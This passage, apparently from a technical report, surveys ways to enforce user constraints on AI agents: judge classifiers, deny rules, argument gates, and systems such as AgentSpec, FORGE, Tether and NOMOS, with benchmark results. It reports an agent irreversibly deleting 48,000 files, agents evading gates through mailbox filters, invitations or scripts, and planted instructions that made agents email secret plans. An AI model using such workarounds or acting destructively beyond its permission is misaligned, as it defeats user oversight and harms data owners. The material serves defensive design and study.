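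Some of the remaining misses in Codex occur because its judge treats limited harm as a substitute for permission. The judge rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but still approved 16 of them, usually because the effects looked small or reversible. A user who says "don't archive anything" expects the agent to obey even though archiving is easy to undo.

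Stronger judges did not solve the problem of vague requests. With the original wording, replacing Codex's default judge with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, but only because it refused every second-stage request and the harness treats a refusal as a block.

### Effects the judge cannot see

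A judge may also lack the facts it needs to apply a clear rule. The command "make clean" usually deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which an ordinary command has a hidden destructive effect, each paired with a harmless version that uses the same request and command. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the rate may differ with Anthropic's default model.

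The paper's own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the judge what changed. If the judge rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state, which brings back deleted files but can't undo a sent email. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.9%.

Earlier tool results can supply some of the missing facts. Yang and colleagues tested judges on commands that cancelled computing jobs by number. Even with the scope stated, the judges missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they saw only the command, and 4% when they also saw earlier results showing who owned each job. Similarly, a judge enforcing the email assistant's $100 limit may see a call to buy item 4471 without the price, and the record of earlier purchases may also be in tool results. Auto mode withholds tool results from its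 judge to protect against planted instructions, so the judge can miss violations that those results would reveal.

### Letting code do part of the judging

A model that knows the rule and the facts can still compare them wrongly. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to write the check and ordinary code to run it. The model reads the safety rules and the agent's log, plans the steps, and writes a short program that calls trusted functions and outputs the verdict. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does more of the work before the agent starts, using a model to turn policy documents into logical rules grouped by action.

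| Step | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the policy | A model, at each check | A model, in advance; people may correct the rules |
| Establishing the facts | A model extracts them from the log | Models and other tools mark each condition true or false |
| Checking the rules | Code written by the model | Code written by the model |
| Final verdict | The code's output | A calculation using weighted rules |

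GuardAgent's use of code helps when a hospital's rules list which databases each role may open. In one case, a nurse's query needed a diagnosis database that nurses may not use. A judge without code wrongly added that database to the permitted list and approved the query, whereas GuardAgent's code compared the databases needed with those permitted and rejected it. Using GPT-4, GuardAgent was right in 98.7% of the hospital cases, compared with 97.5% for the judge without code. On rules for web shopping and travel, the figures were 90.0% and 82.5%. GuardAgent still missed 20 of the 100 violations in the web test, including some where the model failed to connect a request to the relevant rule. Code cannot correct that kind of error because it runs only the check the model wrote.

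ShieldAgent gives each rule a learned weight. It compares the estimated probability P of the situation with the action and without it, and allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

Each probability rises with the total weight of the rules that the situation satisfies, and ε sets the tolerance. Weights reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules, but an action that breaks a low-weight rule may also stay within the tolerance. That is wrong for an instruction like "delete nothing until I approve", which a user does not expect the system to trade off against anything.

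On its creators' benchmark, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and raised false alarms in 4.8% of safe cases. GuardAgent identified 56% to 70% and raised false alarms in 11% to 14%, depending on the type of attack. ShieldAgent took about half as long as GuardAgent, but still more than 30 seconds per case. Both papers used models that are now several generations old.

### Two replies and one constraint

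The email assistant's fourth constraint, "don't commit me to anything", is where a judge has most to offer. Suppose a colleague asks whether the user, Maya, can take over the quarterly report. The assistant drafts two replies:

- **Draft A:** "Yes, that works for us."
- **Draft B:** "I can't promise anything yet. Maya will look at this next week."

A filter that searched for words that signal a promise would get both drafts wrong. Draft A breaks the constraint without using any such word, and Draft B contains "promise" but declines to make one. A judge that reads the colleague's question can see that A accepts the work. B is less clear, because a strict reader could count "Maya will look at this next week" as a small commitment, and the judge has only five words from Maya to interpret.

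The judge also has to see the colleague's question, because Draft A would be harmless if the colleague had asked whether a new link opened properly. The assistant reads incoming mail through a tool, so a judge designed like auto mode's classifier would normally see only the draft and couldn't tell the two cases apart. Letting the judge read the colleague's message would solve this, but an email could contain instructions aimed at the judge.

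Maya could clarify the rule with examples, stating that accepting a deadline, a price or a task counts as a commitment but acknowledging a message does not. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) measured the effect of such additions on 24 models, using synthetic tool calls and 23 rules about hazards such as deleting data. With one-sentence rules, the eight leading models caught 85% to 90% of hazards but interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. For one of them, Jev 1.14, adding examples and counterexamples raised detection from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut unnecessary interruptions from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells this kind of check, and none of the rules concerned commitments in email, but there is no obvious reason the approach would fail there.

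A blunter option is to stop the judge from approving any message to another person. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who set up auto mode this way for email and Slack. With this setup, Maya would read both drafts herself. That is reasonable for a few replies a day, but a large backlog would bring back approval fatigue.

### When the agent and the judge fail together

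If an agent attempts a forbidden action with probability p, and the judge misses a share m of those attempts, the chance that the action goes through is p × m. If p is 10% and m is 17%, that chance is 1.7%. An imperfect judge can therefore remove most of the risk, provided that m reflects the violations this agent attempts.

A shared cause, such as compaction, can make m much higher. Using a different model as the judge doesn't help if both models work from the same incomplete text. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max as both the agent and the judge, so the two may also have shared blind spots.

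A judge's decision on the same action can vary between runs. Across three rounds of decisions on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, with the original requests, Claude Code's judge missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Attackers can also look for wording that gets an action approved. Anthropic advises users who need a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which the harness applies before the call reaches the judge.

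## Enforcing constraints outside the model

A deny rule differs from a judge because no model decides whether it applies. The harness carries out every tool call, so a developer can add code to it that inspects each call before it runs, called a gate. The gate checks predicates, which are conditions that code can evaluate as true or false, such as "every recipient is at example.com". It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

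The predicates can refer to the call itself and to stored state, such as a list of approved deletions, which the gate keeps outside the context. Compaction changes neither the predicates nor the stored state. If a summary drops "delete nothing until I approve", the email assistant may well try to delete something, but the gate will return the same verdict as it would have on the first turn.

### Removing a tool or a credential

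The simplest way to stop an agent from doing something is to withhold the tools and permissions it needs. If the harness offers no delete tool and the agent's mailbox login has no right to delete, the agent cannot delete mail, and no predicate is needed. Restricting the login matters because an agent that can run shell commands and has a login with full rights can write its own program to delete mail.

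This suits a database freeze, for which Baracaldo recommends access controls, but it is too restrictive for a user who plans to approve some deletions later. One compromise is to give the agent a tool that only moves messages to a folder called "To delete". The user then approves each deletion by carrying it out, so the agent never needs permission to delete.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

A developer can also keep the tool and set a rule that blocks its calls or requires the user's approval for them. According to Anthropic, deny rules in Claude Code block a call in every permission mode, including the one that bypasses permission checks, and ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode. An ask rule on the delete tool implements "delete nothing until I approve" almost literally, though on a large mailbox it would soon cause approval fatigue.

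An ask rule also needs someone to answer the approval request. When Claude Code runs unattended in its manual mode, it denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has supplied an allow rule or some other way to approve it. This keeps the constraint in force, but an overnight job may get very little done.

Ready-made modes can permit more than a user would expect from their names. Claude Code's "acceptEdits" mode lets the agent edit files in the working directory without prompting, and it also approves common file commands there, including `rm`, which deletes files. A user who chooses this mode intending to review edits afterwards also lets the agent delete files, unless they add a rule to prevent it.

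### Conditions on arguments

The assistant needs its send tool, so the ban on outside email has to depend on what the agent passes to that tool:

```
before send_email(to, cc, bcc):
    for address in to + cc + bcc:
        if domain(address) != "example.com":
            return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

Small mistakes in code that restricts email to example.com addresses can defeat the restriction. If the code doesn't check the bcc field, the agent can copy in anyone. If it only checks whether an address contains "example.com", it also accepts addresses at example.com.attacker.net.

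Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for writing such rules. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a set of predicates to check and an action to enforce. Their opening example is a bank transfer: the rule triggers before a transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. The ban on outside email would look like this:

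```
rule @company_mail_only
trigger SendEmail
check has_outside_recipient
enforce stop
end
```

The predicate `has_outside_recipient` is an ordinary Python function that receives the user's request and the run so far, and returns true or false. A rule can list several predicates and takes effect only if all are true. A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. In LangChain, a common framework for building agents, AgentSpec intercepts the loop before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

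AgentSpec can enforce a rule by ending the run, asking the user, carrying out a predefined action, or telling the agent's model that it has broken the rule and letting it propose something else. The last option is closer to a reminder than a gate, because the same model still chooses the next step. Ending the run would be drastic for the email assistant, since a single wrong address would make it abandon the whole backlog. Blocking only the offending call would be enough.

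The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent:

- **Coding agents.** Out of 750 risky requests, the agent wrote a program to run in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). The published figure of over 90% matches these counts only if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw in question. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless.
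- **Simulated household robots.** Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With them it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
- **Self-driving cars.** The cars obeyed the relevant traffic law in every run of eight scenarios.

Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run of the robot and coding agents. The accuracy figures need more caution because the researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the hazards in the test sets. The results show that the language can express such rules and that the gate applies them, but they provide little evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated.

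### Approvals that can be used once

To enforce the deletion constraint, the gate has to store the user's approvals:

```
approved = {}        # permanent IDs of messages the user has approved

when the user presses Approve on a displayed list:
    add the ID of every message on the list to approved

before delete(ids):
    if any of ids is not in approved:
        return ASK, showing the unapproved messages
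    remove ids from approved
    return ALLOW
```

If the agent tries to delete eleven newsletters and the user has approved only ten, the gate holds the call and shows the user the unapproved one. Only the Approve button should add to `approved`, so the agent must have no tool that can edit `approved`.

The IDs must be permanent. If "message 3" meant the third message in the inbox, one new email would shift the approval to a different message. The gate also removes each ID from the approval as it allows the deletion, so if the user later restores a newsletter from the bin, the agent needs fresh approval to delete it again. The check and the removal must happen as one uninterrupted step, or two sub-agents could use the same approval at once. This hardly matters when deleting a newsletter, but the same flaw in a payment tool would let agents pay an invoice twice.

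### A running total

For "spend no more than $100", the obvious rule is to block any purchase above $100. This doesn't cap total spending. If L is the limit and each purchase aᵢ satisfies aᵢ ≤ L, then n purchases can cost as much as n × L. The gate has to store what the agent has already spent:

```
limit = 100
committed = 0

before pay(amount):
    if amount <= 0 or committed + amount > limit:
        return BLOCK
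    committed = committed + amount
    return ALLOW

after a payment that certainly failed:
    committed = committed - amount
```

The two rules give different results on the same three orders:

| Order | Limit per purchase | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | Allow | Allow; $80 committed |
| $60 | Allow | Block, because the total would be $140 |
| $20 | Allow | Allow; $100 committed |
| Total spent | $160 | $100 |

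The running total starts at zero and rises only when the new sum stays within the $100 limit, so it can never exceed that limit. This holds even if compaction removes every trace of the $80 order from the agent's context.

The gate adds the amount to the total before the payment goes through, because two orders placed at the same time could otherwise both be checked against the old total and pass. If a payment times out and it's unclear whether the shop charged the card, the gate should keep counting the amount. The user may then get less than $100 of shopping, but that is safer than overspending.

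### Rules over a history of events

Each of these programs serves one tool, and a developer with many such constraints would have to write and maintain many of them. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a general version called FORGE, which evaluates rules against a record of everything that has happened in a system, including across several agents. It works as follows:

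1. FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. It links a model's output to every message in the history that the model read.
2. When an agent attempts an action, FORGE holds it until the record is up to date.
3. FORGE gathers facts about the action and its arguments, the authenticated user behind it, and the earlier events that lead to it.
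4. It evaluates the rules. If any rule denies the action, FORGE blocks it. If none denies it and at least one allows it, the action goes ahead. If no rule applies, a default decides.
5. After a block, FORGE returns an explanation to the agent, which can try something else.

The rules are in Datalog, a long-established query language for databases. The deletion constraint could be one line:

```
Deny(a) :- DeletesMessage(a, m), not Approved(m).
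```

This rule blocks action *a* if the action deletes message *m* and there is no approval for *m*. Datalog suits a gate because evaluation always finishes and the same facts always produce the same verdict.

One test used a medical research system in which several agents query the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval first, and the approval covered only that instance of the agent. When the rule was enforced only by instructions in the prompt, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none. The agents reached the right answer in all 15 trials both with and without FORGE. The average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE, largely because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

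Tying an approval to one agent also settles whether a sub-agent can use an approval the user gave to its parent, which the deletion list does not specify. With FORGE, the developer can write this into the rule. Other rules can depend on the order of events. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to block a coding agent from pushing to a shared repository until security scans had run after the latest edits.

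The checks themselves are fast. On a customer-service benchmark with 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

### Rules that follow the data

Suppose the user relaxes the ban on outside email to "outside email is fine, but send nothing from the client folder". The recipient's address no longer settles the matter, because the gate also has to establish where the text of the message came from. In FORGE's rule language this takes three lines:

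```
ClientData(e) :- ReadFromClientFolder(e).
ClientData(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), ClientData(f).
Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), ClientData(a).
```

The second line refers to itself, so the label passes from a file to the model's notes on it, then to a sub-agent that reads the notes, then to the email the sub-agent drafts. The label should also survive compaction. A model writes the summary after reading the old history, so the summary inherits every label in that history, as long as FORGE records the summarising call.

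Palumbo and colleagues tested a similar rule on an agent that had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained planted instructions to send top-secret plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, and in none when the rule was in force. With the rule in force, it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

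Such labels spread too far. Once the agent has read one client file, everything it writes afterwards carries the label, including unrelated emails. In a larger test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, a strict labelling policy cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.6% but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 33.2%. A finer policy, which checked whether the user had requested each action and where its arguments came from, allowed 0.9% of attacks and completed 62.5% of tasks.

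### Tether and shell commands

Shell commands are harder to check than calls to an email tool because a command's text, such as "make clean", may not reveal its effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, runs the command first, then applies fixed rules to the results to decide whether to permit it. Caper takes a similar approach but shows the results to a judge model instead.

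Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, so changes do not reach the real files. It holds outgoing network requests and records the program's system calls, which programs make to the operating system to open a file or a connection. From these calls it infers a sequence of simple actions of eleven kinds, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If the policy permits all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real files and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

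Tether also keeps a label σ(r) for each file or network address r, and a label T for the agent's context. Some of the update rules, slightly simplified, are:

- reading r: T becomes T ⊔ σ(r)
- writing to r from the context: σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T
- copying s to d: σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ the label of d's folder

The symbol ⊔ means the least strict label that is at least as strict as both labels being combined. If one file is Public and the other Sensitive, the result is Sensitive. Copying a file doesn't change T, because the contents never enter the agent's context. The agent can therefore move a sensitive file without its label applying to every later action.

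These labels let Tether return different verdicts on identical commands. In the paper's example, a company's server inventory is labeled Sensitive, and the policy allows only Public files to be sent to an outside site.

| Step | What the command does | Label of report.txt afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads report.txt | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over report.txt | Sensitive | Allow |
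| 3 | Uploads report.txt, using the same command as step 1 | Sensitive | Block |

A deny rule that matched the text of the command would have to treat steps 1 and 3 alike.

The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties of it, including that secret data never enters the agent's context if it wasn't there at the start. The proofs are about the simple actions that Tether infers from system calls, so they depend on Tether inferring those actions correctly, which nobody has proved. To look for gaps, the researchers had another agent attack the system. Its attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the first version and never against the third. One of the gaps they fixed involved hard links, which give a single file more than one name.

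They then replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks and compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's policy as text | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

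The last row is the most informative because a model given the full policy still allowed more than a tenth of the attacks. Some of these attacks were inside scripts and were not visible from the command line.

However, the comparison favours Tether in two ways. It includes only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which rules out runs that used background processes or databases. The team also refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks, so the 4.7% may be lower than a new user would get. Of the 74 interruptions, 17 occurred because a command such as a text search had opened every file in a folder, including secret ones, and Tether had to assume that the agent had read them. Tracing also slowed the experiments noticeably, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing the tracing tool with a faster one.

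### Where gates fail

A gate controls only the actions that pass through it. FORGE's guarantee depends on intercepting every relevant action and recording events accurately. Palumbo and colleagues list channels FORGE doesn't cover, such as raw network connections opened by the agent's own code. Most attacks that still succeeded in their AgentDojo test used the agent's final written reply, which did not pass through the gate. An email assistant with a perfectly gated delete tool can still delete mail if it also has a shell and can find the mailbox password in a configuration file.

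The agent may also reach the forbidden result through a permitted command. A rule against `rm` does not stop a Python script from deleting the same files. Wang, Poskitt and Sun suggest searching a program's text for a deletion command, which catches the usual wording but misses deletions written in other ways. The email assistant could get around its deletion rule by creating a mailbox filter that discards old newsletters. It could get around the ban on outside email by inviting an outsider to a meeting and putting the message in the invitation. A persistent agent may try such workarounds simply because its first call failed. Listing what the agent may do and blocking everything else is therefore safer than listing what it may not do.

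Stored facts can be wrong too. The running total will be wrong if the agent reports a price of $60 and the shop adds $15 for delivery, or if a $10 purchase turns out to be a monthly subscription. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. A gate that allowed the agent to delete temporary backups would have approved this if it had relied on the agent's description of the folder. A gate should store facts supplied by the harness or the service concerned, such as the amount the card issuer charged.

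### The 48,000 deleted files

A rule can also be tied to a name when the user cares about what the name refers to. An incident from September 2026 illustrates the damage this can do. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer up, and there is no independent confirmation of the losses.

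Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there.

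The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were in the mirror. The script also damaged the folder where Git, the version-control system, keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable.

Neither account mentions an instruction not to delete anything. The developer had asked for a new mirror, and clearing out the old one was a reasonable step towards it. The agent was wrong about what its script would delete, but it had not forgotten or ignored a constraint. A pinned reminder to delete only the mirror would probably not have helped, because the agent appears to have thought it was doing that.

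A simple gate could have made the same mistake. Suppose it allowed deletions only where the path began with `C:\mirror`. The path `C:\mirror\src\main.py` passes this test even if `src` is a junction to the live project. The gate has to find the real location first:

```
before delete(path):
    if real_location(path) is inside real_location("C:\mirror"):
        return ALLOW
    return BLOCK
```

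Claude Code makes a comparable check and does not automatically approve a file change if its path leads outside the permitted folders. But a check on tool calls can cover only the paths that appear in the call. Here the call was to run a script, and the script found the 55,550 paths while it was running. Asking the user first would have helped only if the user had spotted the error in the script.

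Blocking the deletions individually would have required enforcement below the level of the tool call. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, does not work on Windows without an added Linux layer. Even a working sandbox might not have prevented them, because the agent was also repairing the live project and the developer would probably have given it permission to write there. The clean-up script needed narrower permissions than the agent, with the mirror writable and everything else read-only. Tether's trial run would have shown the deletions before they became permanent, but it relies on Linux features.

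### Tools, operating systems and accounts

A developer can enforce a constraint at the tool call, in the operating system, or in the account the agent uses. Anthropic distinguishes the first two by explaining that permission modes control whether Claude asks before acting, while a sandbox controls what the action can reach once it runs.

| Level | What it can check | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
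| Tool call | Arguments, earlier events and the user's approvals | Delete only the ten approved messages | Actions inside a script, or through another tool |
| Operating system | The files, programs and network addresses that a process uses | Make the live project read-only | What a request to a remote service means |
| Account | Whatever permissions the service offers for that login | A mailbox login that cannot delete | What the user has approved in the conversation |

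The operating system would have been the right place to protect the 48,000 files, but it can do little to stop the email assistant from deleting messages. Reading a message and deleting one may both be encrypted requests to the same mail server, and a sandbox that checks only addresses cannot tell them apart.

Limits on the account hold however the agent reaches the service, whether through a tool, a script, a browser or a sub-agent. If the user gives the assistant a $100 prepaid card with no overdraft, the card issuer enforces the spending limit, including delivery charges. The company's mail server may be able to block the assistant's login from sending to outside recipients. The administrator can enforce a database freeze by giving the agent a read-only login. These limits are all cruder than a gate, because the mail server cannot distinguish an approved deletion from an unapproved one,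 and few services offer permissions as specific as "delete these ten messages, once".

Combining the levels avoids some of these gaps. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving the request, so the agent never holds the credential. If the email assistant's mailbox password worked this way, a script that bypassed the gate would reach the mail server without a password, and the server would refuse it.

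## Turning a sentence into an enforced rule

A gate applies its rule the same way to every call, so it repeats any mistake in the rule. Before a gate can enforce "never email anyone outside the company", a person or a model has to turn that sentence into a rule, which involves several decisions that the sentence leaves open.

### The ban on outside email, step by step

The first step is to identify the effect the user wants to prevent. Maya, the email assistant's user, presumably doesn't mind which tools the assistant calls, as long as nothing it does puts a message in an outsider's inbox. The ban covers replies to outsiders who wrote first, because she said "never", but not saving a draft, which nobody receives.

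Next, the developer lists the tools that can have this effect and works out whom each one would reach.

| Tool | Who would get an email |
|---|---|
| Send or forward a message | Everyone in the to, cc and bcc fields |
| Reply to all | Everyone on the thread, even if the call doesn't list them |
| Create or change a calendar event | Every attendee, if the calendar sends invitations by email |
| Share a file | Everyone it is shared with, if the service notifies them |
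| Create a forwarding rule | The forwarding address, for every later message that matches |

The forwarding rule is easy to overlook because creating it sends nothing. The mail service then forwards later messages without a tool call for the gate to check, so the gate has to stop the rule from being created.

The terms also need definitions. "Outside the company" could mean outside its email domain or not employed by it, and the two differ for contractors, who often have a company address. A mailing list such as launch@example.com also has a company address, but a client may be on it, so the gate has to look up the list's members and treat the list as outside the company if it can't. Maya's sentence doesn't make clear whether contractors count as outsiders, so somebody has to ask her. Suppose she answers that they do.

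The next step is to define the rule's scope and exceptions. The ban applies to her whole account and to any sub-agents, and lasts until she lifts it. She named no exceptions, so a model drafting the rule shouldn't invent one for, say, a long-standing supplier.

With these decisions made, the predicate is short:

```
is_outside(address):
    if address is a mailing list:
        return TRUE if its members are unknown
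                    or any member is not an employee
        otherwise return FALSE
    return TRUE if address does not belong to an employee
    otherwise return FALSE

before any call that sends email or sets up forwarding:
    for address in everyone the call would reach:
        if is_outside(address):
            return BLOCK
    return ALLOW
```

To test the rule, the developer needs example actions with known right answers. The table compares two plausible but faulty translations. The narrow one blocks the send tool if any address is not at example.com. The broad one blocks any email or calendar call that involves someone who isn't an employee.

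| Proposed action | Right answer | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Email a client | Block | Block | Block |
| Email a contractor at an example.com address | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| Email a company mailing list that includes a client | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| Invite a client to a meeting | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
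| Set up automatic forwarding to an outside address | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| Forward a client's complaint to a colleague | Allow | Allow | Block (wrong) |
| Save a draft reply to a client | Allow | Allow | Block (wrong) |

The rule in the code gets all eight right if the staff directory is accurate. The last two rows matter as much as the others because the broad rule would pass any test containing only forbidden actions.

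Finally, Maya has to confirm the rule. She may not read code, but she can check a table like this one row by row. She may notice a case she hadn't thought about, such as calendar invitations.

### How NOMOS represents a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automated much of this work for organisations that already have a written policy. NOMOS compiles the policy once, using a model, and a gate then applies the resulting rules without one. Each rule has five parts:

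r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause)

For the airline policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", they are:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| id | AIR-AUTO-FBD-03 |
| type | FORBIDDEN |
| tools | `update_reservation_flights` |
| predicate | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" |

The clause keeps the original wording next to the rule, so that an auditor can compare them.

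A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a call until its predicate is true. The two behave differently when a fact is missing. If the staff directory is down, a FORBIDDEN rule with the predicate "a recipient is an outsider" would let an email through, because the predicate can't be shown to be true. A PRECONDITION rule with the predicate "every recipient is an employee" would block it for the same reason. NOMOS therefore favours preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, which would include "delete nothing until I approve".

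The model can only choose predicates from a fixed vocabulary of 34, which covers three areas of customer service. Each predicate comes with code that evaluates it, a list of the arguments it reads, and a list of the tools that can change its result. The model selects only the condition under which to block, and the compiler works out from that condition whether the rule is FORBIDDEN or PRECONDITION. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy permitted.

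The gate accepts facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, so it doesn't record an approval if the agent writes "the user has approved this transfer". Each confirmation covers only one attempt. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the agent's retry because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent then transferred the customer to a human instead of asking for confirmation again.

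### Checking rules before they run

Compilation has four stages. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses, a model proposes rules for each clause, code checks the proposals, and code writes out the rules that pass. The model proposes rules five times, and the compiler keeps only those that appear in a majority of the runs.

Yu and colleagues counted the structural defects that the checks found in two policies:

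| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the only tools that could satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| The predicate reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total defects, out of all proposed rules | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

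The first defect came from a sensible clause that required the agent to authenticate each customer before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that point. The check removed those two tools from the rule and left the rest of the rule in place.

After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped proposals without a majority, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. To test the checks, the researchers turned them off for a second set of proposals. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. The checks only compare names of tools, arguments and predicates, so they need no model. But they examine rules mostly one at a time, so two rules that pass separately can still block each other's tools.

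The ban on outside email can fail if its rule checks the wrong argument name. In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on agents, the model gave an email tool a predicate that reads an argument called `recipient`, but the tool's argument is called `recipients`. The rule looked correct but never blocked anything. Yu and colleagues added a check that replaces such a predicate with a broader one. On simulated Slack tasks, where this repair was the only difference, successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none. But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the broader predicate refuses any channel or link that the user did not name.

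### Rules that work but mean something else

A rule can pass every structural check and still differ in meaning from the clause it came from. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the policy allowed them. NOMOS looks for such mistakes by replaying recorded sessions from an agent without a gate. In the sessions where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, so NOMOS flagged it.

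Smaller mismatches are harder to find. The rule about basic economy flights blocks every call to the tool that changes bookings, but another part of the policy lets customers upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. In a sample of recorded sessions, all 15 calls that this rule blocked were attempts to change only the cabin. The researchers' hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

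Another rule was too weak. A travel policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, an attacker's instructions caused it to add a hotel booking to the user's calendar.

Yu and colleagues also cite results for AgentSpec, the rule language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced. Rules that a model generated for household robots had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so they rarely flagged anything harmless but missed nearly three hazards in ten. A user who reviews a model's rules should therefore check for omissions as well as errors.

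### NOMOS test results

The main test ran an agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The researchers counted violations with their hand-written rules, which cover 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, rather than with the rules the gate enforced.

| Measure | No gate | NOMOS gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
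| Retail changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant. The agent became more consistent on airline tasks, where its estimated chance of completing the same task three times in a row rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, a statistically significant increase. It also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the gate refused 226 attempts.

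On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. In 8 of 288 runs, however, the agent sent an attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the rules allow. The gate also reduced completion of ordinary tasks, by only 5 percentage points for travel but from 90.5% to 14.3% for Slack. Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it hasn't read yet, such as a link a colleague posted, and the gate cannot distinguish that link from one an attacker planted.

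The company behind NOMOS, Corners, has published the rules and test records but not the software, so outsiders cannot repeat the compilation.

### What people still write by hand

NOMOS leaves the hardest definitions to people, who have to write the policy, choose the predicates, write the code that evaluates each predicate, and list the arguments it reads and the tools that can change its result. For the ban on outside email, a developer would still have to write the predicate that checks whether an address belongs to an employee. The question about contractors would come up at that point, because the model would only connect the predicate to Maya's sentence and to the right tools.

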